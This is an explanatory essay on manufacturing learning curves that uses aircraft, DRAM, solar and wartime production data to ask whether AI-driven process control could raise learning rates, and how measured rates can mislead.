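# Whether AI-driven design and process control could raise manufacturing learning rates above historical norms

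## Learning curves and what counts as a normal learning rate

In manufacturing, a learning curve relates the unit cost of a product to cumulative output, the number of units its makers have produced so far. For many products, from wartime bombers to memory chips, unit cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubled. Factories now use AI to adjust machines, choose experiments and replace some physical trials with simulation, so costs might fall by more with each doubling than they did in the past. Judging whether they could requires a historical rate for comparison, but people quote the historical figures with more confidence than is warranted.

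### The formula

The standard form of the curve is

cost of unit Q = c1 × Q^-b

where c1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output and b is the learning exponent. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^-b wherever the doubling starts, so the learning rate equals 1 − 2^-b.

If the first unit costs $100 and b is 0.32, the second unit costs about $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51, the 100th $23 and the 200th $18. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by about 20%, which McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give as a typical reported value. The first doubling takes only one more unit, but going from the 100th to the 200th takes 100 more. At a constant learning rate, costs therefore fall more slowly as a product ages, unless output keeps growing.

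Engineers often quote the percentage of unit labour or cost that remains after cumulative output doubles, instead of the percentage reduction. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives aircraft assembly an 80% rate of learning because the eighth plane took 80% as much labour as the fourth, which is a learning rate of 20%. A higher percentage means slower learning, so a 90% curve has a learning rate of 10%, half that of an 80% curve.

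### Aircraft

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the relation in 1936. He had little data by modern standards. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of Boeing's bomber production, reports that one of Wright's data series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Wright's estimates nonetheless established the "20 percent learning curve" as the normal rate for aircraft.

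Wright's 1936 curve plotted the average labour cost of all the airplanes built up to that point, not the cost of the latest one, as Colasuonno (1967) points out in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The US Government Accountability Office still teaches this version. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units on a 90% curve cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Units 11 to 20 must therefore average only $80 each, since all twenty cost $1,800 and the first ten account for $1,000 of it. Over a long run, average cost and unit cost fall by the same percentage per doubling, but they can differ a good deal on the early units. Colasuonno also notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th unit, so even the original learning curve was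 not a single straight line on a logarithmic graph.

The choice of what to measure matters much more than the choice of average. Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle delivered five B-17 bombers in September 1941, each of which took 142,837 hours of direct labour. By August 1944 each bomber took 15,316 hours. Mishina's simplest fit to the monthly data gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%. But the price the government paid fell only 40% over 6,847 aircraft, from $242,200 for the first B-17 of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last, or about 4% per doubling. The two rates are consistent because materials made up most of the cost of a complete airplane and Boeing kept improving the design.

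Learning rates also depend on the kind of work. Colasuonno reports a 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch in which the average learning rate was about 25% for assembly and about 13% for machining. Colasuonno interprets this to mean that hand work improves faster than machine-paced work. Yet chip production has had about the same learning rate as Wright's aircraft, even though machines do almost everything in chip factories. The reasons have to do with how chips fail.

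### Across industries

The broadest early test came from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected inflation-adjusted unit prices or costs for 62 technologies, over spans of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted several formulas to the data up to some past year and compared the forecasts with later prices or costs. Wright's formula forecast best, closely followed by a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage per year regardless of output.

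The near-tie arises because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls at a steady rate m per year and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g per year, cost automatically follows Wright's formula, with b = m/g. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether making more units causes cost to fall. Because the learning rate depends on m/g, an unusual value of either m or g will also produce an unusual learning rate.

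Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated exponents for 51 products, and their numbers make the point nicely. The price of solar modules fell by about 12% a year on a logarithmic scale while cumulative output grew by about 32%, which gives b = 0.38 and a learning rate of 23%. Milk, on the other hand, comes out with an exponent of 2.6, which would be a learning rate of 83%. Dairy farmers have not discovered a secret that eluded the solar industry. Milk output hardly grows, and Lafond and colleagues add an estimate of all the milk that farmers produced before the data begin, so cumulative output would take about a century to double. Dividing an ordinary annual improvement by almost no growth gives an enormous exponent. (The milk series also tracks a measure of performance, not cost.)

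Even without such oddities, the range is wide. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. The paper adds that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, because their costs have not fallen much over the long run. McNerney and colleagues suggest one reason for the spread. In their model, engineers improve a product by trial and error, and changing one component also affects those connected to it. The exponent is smaller when each change affects more components.

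### How a chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that in modern plants is usually 300 mm across. The fab builds many copies of the same chip side by side on each wafer, one layer at a time. For a typical layer:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it.
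3. A developer washes away part of the coating, leaving some of the film bare.
4. An etching tool removes the bare film, often with a plasma of reactive gas.
5. The fab strips off the remaining coating, cleans the wafer and moves on.

Other steps fire atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer, or polish it flat. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, and a wafer can spend two or three months in the fab. Each tool runs a recipe that sets its pressure, power, gas flow, temperature and time.

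Between steps, engineers measure some of the wafers to check film thickness, line width, alignment and stray particles. This work, called metrology, takes time and expensive equipment, so most wafers go unmeasured at most steps. When the last layer is finished, a tester touches fine electrical probes to every chip and records which chips work. The manufacturer then saws the wafer apart, packages the good chips and tests them again.

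### Yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. It has an outsized effect on cost because the fab spends the same money on a wafer whether or not its chips work.

The simplest model of yield assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another. If the defect density is D defects per square centimetre and a chip has area A, the chip will catch A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare random events, then gives the chance that it catches none:

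Y = exp(−A × D)

At 0.5 defects per cm², a 1 cm² chip has a yield of exp(−0.5), or 61%. Reducing the defect density to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield to exp(−0.1), or 90%. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 600 such chips, so the number of working chips per wafer rises from about 365 to about 540. If the wafer costs the same to process, the cost of each working chip falls by a third.

For a bigger chip the same clean-up is worth far more. At 4 cm² the yield goes from 14% to 67%, and the cost per working chip falls by about 80%. (Real defects tend to cluster, which wastes several of them on a chip that was already dead. Actual yields are therefore usually somewhat better than the Poisson formula predicts, and fabs use modified versions of it.)

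However, yield cannot exceed 100%, so a fab that has reached 90% can cut its cost per working chip by at most another 10% through higher yield. To cut it further, the fab has to process wafers more cheaply or fit more chips onto each one.

### Memory chips

The best-known learning rates for chips come from Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which covers seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from chips holding about 4,000 bits (4K) to chips holding about 16 million (16M). Irwin and Klenow write that learning in this industry takes the form of rising yields. As much as 90% of early output can be faulty, and with experience that share can drop below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost per working chip to a ninth, about the same reduction as ten doublings at a 20% learning rate. Yield could therefore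 account for much of what people call learning in memory chips.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from 32 firms' quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 and the average selling price. They used an economic model in which each firm chooses how much to produce, and its markup depends on its market share and on how strongly buyers respond to price. The estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% across chip generations and averaged 20%. The 10% estimate, for the 16M chip, deserves little weight because it is based on six quarters of data and its standard error is nearly as large as the estimate itself. A second method gave 16% for the same chip.

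They also found that little learning carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next, with marginally significant effects in only two of the seven.

Before this study, the standard learning rate for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow found that economists had taken this figure from a 1983 government report, which took it from a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce figure came from data in a Morgan Stanley newsletter and described the average price of integrated circuits between 1964 and 1975, but at some point in this chain it came to be treated as a measure of cost.

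Prices can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. The first firm to sell a new memory chip has the market to itself, but it may later face 20 competitors. Under Irwin and Klenow's assumption about how buyers respond to price, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its cost, while a firm with a tenth of the market charges about 1.06 times its cost. The price would drop by more than half even if nobody in the industry learned anything. When Irwin and Klenow ran simple price regressions on their data, they got learning rates of 16% to 24%, close to their cost estimates. This agreement is reassuring for DRAM, but I would not count on finding it in other industries.

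Other researchers' estimates for the same chips vary widely. Irwin and Klenow estimated a learning rate of 21% for the 4K chip, compared with 7% in an earlier study they cite. For the 1M chip they estimated 17%, compared with 36% in another study, which used one year of output data.

### What "above historical norms" means

The table converts the main figures to learning rates and lists what each one measures.

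| Product | Learning rate | What fell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber | 28% | Direct labour hours | Mishina |
| DRAM, within a generation | 10–27% (average 20%) | Cost, inferred from prices | Irwin and Klenow |
| DRAM, across generations | 38% | Price or cost | Lafond and colleagues |
| Transistors | 44% | Price or cost | Lafond and colleagues |
| Solar modules | 23% | Price | Lafond and colleagues |
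| Beer | 15% | Price or cost | Lafond and colleagues |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | Price or cost | Lafond and colleagues |
| Wind turbines | 5% | Price or cost | Lafond and colleagues |

The two DRAM rows differ mainly because a series that spans generations also includes the gain from fitting more memory onto each chip. Both rates are valid, but a fab has not improved on 20% if its rate is higher only because it comes from the kind of series that gives 38%. Yields are even harder to compare. In the 1 cm² example, the same improvement can be reported as an 80% fall in defect density or a 33% fall in cost per working chip.

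A learning rate can be above historical norms by exceeding either the product's own past rate or the range for products of its class. The class range is often too wide to be much use. For example, wind turbines could triple their learning rate to 15%, and it would still be unremarkable compared with beer's. The range for DRAM is narrow enough to be useful, because a 30% learning rate for a new generation, estimated the same way, would exceed the rates of all those in Irwin and Klenow's study. In most other cases, the product's own past rate, on the same measure, is the better comparison.

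Even then, one decade of unusually fast cost declines is weak evidence that the learning rate has risen. The error rates that Nagy and colleagues report imply that a typical ten-year forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5. Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20%, and AI raises it to 27%. After four doublings of output, which might well take ten years, the product would cost 31% less than its old curve predicted. Forecast errors of that size are common even when the learning rate hasn't changed.

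## Telling a steeper curve from a one-off gain

Even a perfectly measured series of costs would leave a problem. Costs can fall unusually fast for several doublings without any lasting change in the learning rate, because one big improvement that arrives over a few years looks much like a faster rate of improvement. Adding one term to the learning curve helps to separate the two:

cost = c1 × (k × Q)^-b

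The new term, k, is learning per unit, or the useful knowledge a factory gains from each unit it makes, relative to a baseline of 1. A factory with k = 2 learns as much from 1,000 units as it would have learned from 2,000 at the baseline. AI could raise k by, for example, letting engineers trace a defect from one bad wafer instead of ten. Unless a source is named, the worked numbers below are original calculations that illustrate the algebra and are not estimates for any real factory.

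### What a one-off gain does

If k rises to a new level and stays there, it can move outside the power:

cost = (c1 × k^-b) × Q^-b

A one-off gain lowers the constant in the learning-curve equation but leaves the exponent b unchanged. On a logarithmic graph, the whole line moves down and keeps its slope.

For a product with a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32, so raising k to 10 multiplies the cost by 10^-0.32, or about 0.48. The factory would otherwise need about 3.3 doublings of output to get the same reduction, since 2^3.3 is about 10. That is a large saving, but the next doubling of output still cuts the cost by 20%, as it would have done without AI.

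The time such a gain saves depends on how fast the industry is growing. If cumulative output doubles every two years, a gain equivalent to 3.3 doublings saves more than six years. If it doubles every month, the same gain saves a little over three months.

### How a one-off gain passes for a steeper curve

Factories rarely adopt a new technique all at once. Suppose the underlying learning rate is 20%, and k, the factor by which the technique multiplies effective cumulative output, climbs steadily from 1 to 10 while actual cumulative output doubles three times. Costs then fall to 24% of their starting level, as if output had doubled 6.3 times. An analyst who spreads this fall over the three actual doublings will report a learning rate of 37.5%, higher than Irwin and Klenow found for any generation of DRAM. If k then stays at 10, the measured rate returns to 20% over the fourth doubling.

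A one-off gain can look like a steeper curve even without slow adoption. The formula assumes that AI draws ten times as much knowledge from everything the factory has ever made, which might be possible if the factory kept very good records. If the gain applies only to new units, a sudden jump in k cuts the cost by 54% over the next doubling, then by 28%, 23% and 22% over the following three. The average over the first three doublings is again about 37%. A one-off gain should produce a fading rate like this, but data that stop after two or three doublings won't show the fading.

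Averaging over a longer period only partly removes the effect of a one-off gain. A single line fitted through ten doublings that include the tenfold gain still gives a learning rate of about 26%, and one through twenty doublings gives about 23%. The better test is to exclude the adoption period and estimate the learning rate afterwards.

Solar heating for German swimming pools seems to be a real case. The International Energy Agency, or IEA, analysed it in a book on experience curves published in 2000. The first installations in 1975 cost 3,000 marks per square metre, and by 1987 the cost was 100 to 200 marks. One line through all the data from 1975 to 1993 gives a learning rate of 30%. But from 1982 builders switched from one kind of device, the collector, to another, the absorber. The IEA assumes a learning rate of 18% for each device and gets 40–45% for the years of the switch. On this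 reading the 30% describes neither technology, and anyone who had used it to forecast the cost of absorbers would have been too optimistic. (The 18% is a standard value that the agency borrowed, and the costs of individual projects were too scattered to test it properly.)

### What a lasting rise requires

For the curve to become permanently steeper, learning per unit has to keep growing as output grows. The simplest case is k = Q^g, where g sets how fast k grows relative to output. Substituting this into the formula gives

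cost = c1 × Q^-b(1+g)

so the new exponent is b(1 + g). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent of 0.322 and one of 30% to an exponent of 0.515. The ratio between them is 1.6, so g must be about 0.6.

To sustain the 30% rate, k has to reach about 63 times its baseline after ten doublings and about 4,000 times after twenty. The factory therefore needs another tenfold gain in learning per unit every five and a half doublings. A better sensor or a cleverer way of choosing experiments might supply one of these gains, but the curve stays steeper only if they keep coming.

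AI might instead raise b directly, for instance by making a complex design easier to improve, which is possible under the model that treats improvement as search. Cost data alone could not show whether b had risen or k was growing steadily, but the difference doesn't matter for forecasting.

The gain also has to reach most of the product's cost. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) describes composite curves, which give each component its own learning rate and add up the costs. The parts that learn fastest shrink as a share of the total, so the overall rate moves towards that of the slower parts. In one study it reviews, of devices that make hydrogen from water, the metal plates between the cells had a learning rate of 18% and made up 51% of the initial cost. After manufacturers had made 1,000 times as many cells, the plates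 would make up 24% of the cost by then.

The same thing would happen to a product if AI improved only part of its production. Suppose the AI-assisted half of the initial cost has a learning rate of 30% and the other half stays at 20%. The product's cost falls by 25% over the first doubling but by only about 22% over the tenth, because the AI-assisted part has by then shrunk to about a fifth of the total. That part would keep its steeper curve, but the product's overall learning rate would gradually fall most of the way back to 20%.

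### Learning per doubling and learning per year

So far k has grown with output. But much of what makes AI better, such as new models and cheaper computing, arrives with the calendar, whether or not a particular factory makes anything. If k and Q each grow at a steady rate over time, then

measured exponent = b × (1 + growth of k ÷ growth of Q)

where both growth rates are in doublings per year. The table applies this to a product whose learning rate would otherwise be 20%, with k doubling every year.

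| Cumulative output doubles | Yearly fall in cost without AI | Yearly fall in cost with AI | Measured learning rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 2% | 22% | 91% |
| Every year | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Every month | 93% | 94.5% | 21.5% |

AI contributes the same amount in every row: at the end of the year, the product costs 20% less than it would have cost without AI. The measured learning rates nevertheless run from absurdly high to barely above normal. The first row repeats the trouble with milk, where slow growth in output inflates the exponent. The last row is more important, because an industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories and robots build more and better factories and robots, might involve doubling times far shorter than a year. Very fast production would hide AI's contribution almost completely. (The forecasters Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo have debated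 how AI would affect learning in such an expansion.)

Cheaper products also sell more, which makes the learning rate harder to interpret. Suppose output would double every year without AI, makers pass on their savings, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1%. With k doubling yearly, costs fall by 42% a year, compared with 36% without the extra sales, because those sales bring extra experience. Yet the measured learning rate drops from 36% to 31%, since output is also growing faster. Someone who looked only at the learning rate would wrongly conclude that the extra sales had reduced AI's benefit.

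Ordinary progress also depends partly on the passage of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War. Battlefield needs largely determined orders, and output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not rise in step with time as it usually does. The passage of time accounted for about a third of the fall in labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit cost across 523 products, and 54% of the fall in an index of contract prices. They attribute the rest to experience.

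If these proportions hold elsewhere, the historical norm depends on how fast output grows. Suppose half of a normal 20% learning rate came from the passage of time, in an industry whose output doubled every year. If output began to double every month, outside knowledge would have a twelfth of the time to arrive during each doubling, and the learning rate would fall to about 11%. A factory that still achieved 20% would be remarkable, but its learning rate would look ordinary next to the historical one.

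For a buyer or forecaster interested in a particular date, the annual fall in cost is often more useful than the learning rate. The learning rate measures only how much cost falls for a given growth in output, so anyone claiming that AI has raised it should also report the growth rate of output.

### A checklist for measured learning rates

1. The data should cover many doublings after the AI came into full use. Lafond and colleagues found that solar prices depart from their curve by about 14.5% in a typical year. With that much noise, and at solar's historical growth rate, the gap between a 20% and a 30% learning rate would take about 19 years, or nine doublings, to reach two standard errors, even if the old rate were certain. For DRAM prices, which are much noisier, it would take more than 35 years. Records of cost from inside a single factory should be less noisy than prices across an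 industry, so they could settle the matter sooner.

The measured learning rate also depends on the start date. ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap for solar power, gives a rate of 26.0% for solar modules between 1976 and 2025, but 40.8% if the series starts in 2006. Output grew about a thousandfold between the end of 2003 and the end of 2025, so the later period covers a lot of growth. However, it starts during a period when, according to ITRPV, market swings pushed prices well away from the long-run line, and it ends in a glut. Solar may have moved to a steeper curve, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

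2. The product should stay the same, and cost and output should refer to the same thing. Solar prices are usually per watt, so they fall when panels become more efficient, even if each panel costs as much as before. ITRPV puts the gain from efficiency alone at 8.0% per doubling since 2010. That is a real benefit to the buyer, but it is no evidence that factories have become better at making a given panel.

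Mismatched measures of cost and output can greatly distort a learning rate. The IEA found a learning rate of 32% for American wind power between 1985 and 1994 by comparing the cost of electricity with the amount generated. Comparing the same costs with the megawatts installed would have given 83%. Turbines were producing more electricity per megawatt as their owners chose better sites and larger machines, so the second calculation leaves out much of the experience behind the falling cost.

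3. The figures should be costs, since profit margins can shrink as competitors arrive. In a typical cycle, which the IEA takes from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, prices first fall more slowly than costs, then faster, and finally at the same rate. Between 1976 and 1996 the price of solar modules went through phases with learning rates of 16%, 47% and 21%. The 47% might look like a breakthrough in manufacturing, but a change in competition could produce it with no change at all in the cost curve.

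Memory chips are currently an extreme example. Contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). By the third quarter, the industry's revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier on only about 4% more shipments, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Prices rose because AI data centres wanted more memory than the fabs could supply, not because manufacturers had become worse at making it. When prices eventually fall, a price-based learning curve that starts in 2026 will look steep, and analysts may be tempted to credit the AI in the fabs.

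4. Costs should include computing and research. In the swimming pool case, the German government spent 29 million marks on research, development and demonstration. All the installations up to 1990 cost about 26 million. The cost per square metre fell spectacularly, but the research bill was as large as everything that builders had spent on the product, and it does not appear in the curve. A chip maker that runs fewer test wafers and rents a great many processors instead could produce the same illusion.

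Ouassou and colleagues describe a standard remedy, a two-factor curve with one exponent for output and another for research spending. An analyst who leaves research out credits its effects to output. This does little harm to forecasts while research and output grow together, as they often have. The error becomes serious when a company's use of computing grows much faster than its output, as one would expect if learning came to depend on computation. The steep part of the curve might then last only as long as the computing budget kept growing.

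A fall in labour hours can likewise be mistaken for learning by workers. Such learning was once the standard explanation for the rapid gains in building Liberty ships, the mass-produced American cargo vessels of the Second World War. A later study, cited in Lafond and colleagues' paper on wartime production, found that most of the improvement came from additional capital equipment.

5. There should be a comparison group. The companies that adopt AI first may simply be the best run, and they might have improved faster anyway. The wartime paper also cites a 1945 study of shipbuilding in which rates of cost reduction differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. The best comparison would therefore be between production lines at one company that make the same product and receive the AI at different times.

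This comparison will understate the gain if engineers apply what they learn from the AI to the lines without it, because those lines will improve too. The lines also need to expand at similar speeds. Otherwise, a line that expands slowly could show a higher learning rate than one that expands quickly, even if the AI helped both equally.

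## Finding out what the learning comes from

Computation can replace output as the source of learning only if something other than output has been lowering costs. Several other things usually grow with the number of units made, and any of them might be the cause. They differ in how much they depend on making more units.

| Possible source | How it lowers cost | Does it need more units? |
|---|---|---|
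| Repetition by workers | People get faster and make fewer mistakes | Yes |
| Experiments and engineering analysis | Engineers trace a fault and change the process | Some, to study and test on |
| Research spending | Laboratories develop new materials and methods | Mostly not |
| Better equipment | New machines are faster or more precise | No, though sales help to pay for them |
| Scale | Bigger plants spread their fixed costs more thinly | It needs high output per year, not a large total |
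| Passage of time | Ideas and better inputs arrive from elsewhere | No |

Repetition, the traditional explanation for learning curves, accounts for very little of the improvement in at least one modern factory. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a study in which the economists Levitt, List and Syverson followed a car assembly plant through its first year after a major redesign. The defect rate fell along a typical learning curve. Midway through the year, the plant added a second crew. After a week of training, that crew's defect rate on its first full day matched that of the original crew, which had been building the car for months. Most of the improvement evidently came from the plant's procedures, which newcomers could learn in a week.

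### Why cost records rarely settle the matter

When cumulative output grows at a steady rate, cost data can't show whether costs fall with output or with time, because both would produce the same pattern. Lafond and colleagues credit Sahal with first noticing this, in 1979. Only a change in growth can distinguish the two explanations. If production stopped, for example, costs would stop falling if they depended on output, but would keep falling as before if they depended on time.

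An analyst can try to allow for both causes at once:

cost = constant × Q^-b × e^-(h × t)

Here t is time in years and h is the yearly rate at which cost would fall with no added experience. If cumulative output Q grows at a steady rate g, the two terms merge into one and cost falls at the rate b × g + h. The analyst can estimate that sum but not its two parts separately.

Output fluctuates, which helps a little, but cumulative output fluctuates much less because adding up everything made so far smooths out the good and bad years. In their wartime study, Lafond and colleagues list some of the problems this has caused. When Papineau added a time trend to learning curves for renewable energy, the estimated effect of experience shrank a great deal. Even at the car plant, the estimated effects of experience and time had opposite signs in weekly data, and the researchers needed the larger daily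 dataset to avoid this.

Lower costs can also cause higher output, instead of resulting from it. What's New Under the Sun imagines a solar industry whose costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. Each 20% price cut doubles the amount people buy, so cumulative output also doubles every two years, from 0.4 megawatts in 1976 to 0.8 in 1978 and 1.6 in 1980. A graph of cost against cumulative output then shows an exact 20% learning rate, even though production did nothing to lower costs. As long as sales grow only because prices fall, the graph will show 20% whatever causes the price cuts, because the learning rate in this example measures only how customers respond to price.

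The wartime data avoid much of this trouble, because orders depended little on price and did not grow steadily. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, which counts against scale as the explanation, since monthly output was shrinking. (Mishina found the opposite at Boeing, where productivity stopped growing once production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues report that this does not hold across their data.)

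Their roughly equal split between experience and time is good evidence that something connected with production lowers costs, but it does not identify what. "Experience" in their analysis includes anything that grows with output, including research and engineering, and "time" includes everything else. Better equipment could be part of either. They cite a 1993 study of individual plants by Bahk and Gort, in which the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, after the analysis accounted for how modern each plant's equipment was.

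### Giving research its own exponent

The two-factor curve shows how large the error from leaving out research can be. With minus signs to match the earlier formulas, the version that Ouassou and colleagues describe is

cost = c0 × (Q ÷ Q0)^-b × (R ÷ R0)^-r

where R is research spending, r is its exponent, and c0, Q0 and R0 are the values at the start. Suppose each doubling of output cuts cost by 10% and each doubling of research cuts it by 11%. If both double every year, cost falls by 20% a year. A one-factor curve, based on output alone, would put the effect of production at 20%, twice its true size.

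If the company then doubled its output but held research constant, its cost would fall by only 10%. If it quadrupled research each time output doubled, the measured learning rate would rise to 29%, although neither exponent had changed. AI that made research much cheaper could have the same effect, because each dollar would buy more research.

Two-factor curves are hard to estimate. Research budgets and output tend to grow together, so it is again hard to separate their effects, and analysts often have no usable research data. Söderholm and Sundqvist, whose work on energy technologies Lafond and colleagues review, found that when a model included both research and a time trend, the trend tended to absorb the effect of research, while the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable. Some of what other studies attribute to the passage of time may therefore be due to research.

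Scale can inflate learning rates too. For plants that make hydrogen from natural gas, Ouassou and colleagues report one estimated learning rate of 27% and another of 11%, give or take 6 points. The lower figure comes from a study that adjusted for plant size. The two studies also measured cost differently, so scale probably accounts for only part of the gap.

### Engineers and volume in chip fabs

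Factory records can show what a plant's engineers were doing while its costs fell, which industry-wide prices can't. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used such evidence to ask whether yields rise as a by-product of volume. They concluded that the learning curve in chip fabs comes from deliberate work to improve yields and reduce costs.

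The fullest account of the underlying analysis is in a companion paper, *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996). The data came from a benchmarking project at the University of California, Berkeley, which tracked the defect densities of new processes each quarter in fabs around the world. The statistical model related the improvement in defect density to production volume, engineering effort and the way each company organised development. Companies could speed up improvement by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving, so volume alone did not determine how fast a process improved.

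The extra engineering mainly reduced parametric defects, which occur when a step exceeds its physical tolerances, for example by leaving a film too thick. These defects are a bigger problem in new processes, whose settings engineers don't yet understand well. Experiments would plausibly help here, since fixing the defects requires finding out which settings work.

Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process drew scarce engineers away from the older ones in the same fab and disrupted the learning there. This may be even better evidence of where the learning comes from. The older lines were still making wafers, so if the learning came from volume, losing some engineers should not have mattered much.

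More production did not reliably make up for a bad start either. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM chips, using actual yields and an assumed cost of $1,000 per wafer. A chip cost about $15 before yield losses. One early producer's poor yield made its chips cost almost $14 more than those from the best process at the time. The differences narrowed with experience, but some remained after three years.

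All of this evidence is observational. Managers choose where to send their engineers, and companies that employ more engineers may be better run in other ways. Differences between firms remained significant after the analysis controlled for the measured practices, and those practices explained much less among makers of custom chips. The study found that two fabs with the same volume could learn at different speeds, depending on what their engineers did, but this does not mean that volume was irrelevant.

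Robert Leachman and David Hodges, who worked on the same Berkeley project, found a similarly wide spread in overall performance. Fabs with similar tools differed by factors of 3 to 5 on key measures such as defect density and the time a wafer took to get through the plant, so buying good equipment was clearly not enough. The comparison also suggests how AI could produce a large gain without a steeper learning curve. If it brought the weakest fabs up to the standard of the best, their costs would drop sharply, but only once, and the best fabs would gain nothing.

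### What makes an experiment informative

If engineers are the source of much of the learning, the next question is how they learn. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) distinguishes between learning that comes from experience alone and learning that comes from deliberate activity, usually a series of experiments. Engineers plan a trial, set it up, run it and analyse the result, which suggests the next trial.

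In a controlled experiment, engineers change something and compare the result with an unchanged group. A fab might process 14 wafers with a new recipe and 10 with the old one. In a natural experiment, engineers look for patterns in the ordinary variation of production without changing anything. This is cheap and can use enormous samples, but two variables may move together because of a third that nobody measured, and past data can't show how a completely new procedure will behave. A simulated experiment replaces the factory with a mathematical model. Bohn and Lapré place it at the far end of a range that runs from the full production line through pilot lines and laboratories to equations.

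How much engineers learn from any of these depends on speed, cost, noise and fidelity (how closely the trial resembles the place where they will use the result). It also depends on the quality of the idea, since most proposed changes to a mature process would make it worse. Noise is a serious obstacle. In all but one of the plants that Bohn (1995) studied, engineers had more than a 20% chance of missing a 3% improvement in yield.

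An example from Bohn and Lapré shows how much the design of an experiment can matter. Suppose engineers suspect that something in layer 10 of a 30-layer chip is making it slow, and each layer takes two days. If they test a change on wafers started from bare silicon and wait for finished chips, they need 60 days. Using wafers from normal production that already have nine layers cuts this to 42 days, but the effect of the change is still mixed up with random variation from all 30 layers. If they can measure the right electrical property straight after layer 10, they get an answer in a few days with much less noise. But they have to know what to measure and be confident that the change won't upset a later step.

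Experiments also compete with production for the same machines. A fab can move test wafers to the front of every queue, which roughly halves the wait for results but delays everything else. Fabs typically use a new process only for experiments at first, then cut the experimental share to roughly 5%, and stop experimenting near the end of the product's life.

Learning per unit can vary widely because so much depends on how engineers experiment. At one semiconductor company, the cumulative output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 200, in disguised units. Bohn and Lapré attribute the range to factors including better systems for experiments and observation, knowledge carried over from other products, and changes in funding for experiments. This twentyfold spread within one company, well before modern AI, is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount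 of learning per unit.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially. The gains came from research, through new materials, changes in processes and smaller features. These cases refute the claim that technologies improve only as companies make and sell them. They are weaker evidence about factories, because researchers can greatly improve a device without learning how to mass-produce it cheaply.

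Moving the learning out of production would not stop it from slowing down either. What's New Under the Sun describes a model by Auerswald and colleagues in which a factory makes the same amount in every period, tries random changes to its process at a steady rate and keeps those that help. Improvements come quickly at first, then rarely. When changing one step also affects several others, the model produces roughly a standard learning curve. If AI ran the same random trials on a computer, cost would presumably follow the same curve, with trials in place of units. To do better, AI would have to keep increasing the number of trials very quickly or choose them better.

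### What production still supplies

The case that people learn from output itself is strongest where engineers don't know what to look for. At the car plant, two parts occasionally failed to fit together. Workers and inspectors noticed, and the plant traced the problem to a moulded part whose shape varied too much. A small change to the plastic fixed it. An engineer could have tested that plastic in a laboratory beforehand, but only if they had already suspected it might cause a problem.

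Some faults are also too rare for an experiment to catch. If a fault affects one chip in 100,000, a fab must make about 300,000 chips to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 600 chips per wafer, that means 500 wafers, compared with 24 in the test lot described above. A fault this rare may matter a great deal to a customer who needs reliable chips, but it has almost no effect on yield, so finding it would hardly change the cost of a working chip. Rare faults are therefore a better argument for testing in production than for thinking that output matters to learning rates.

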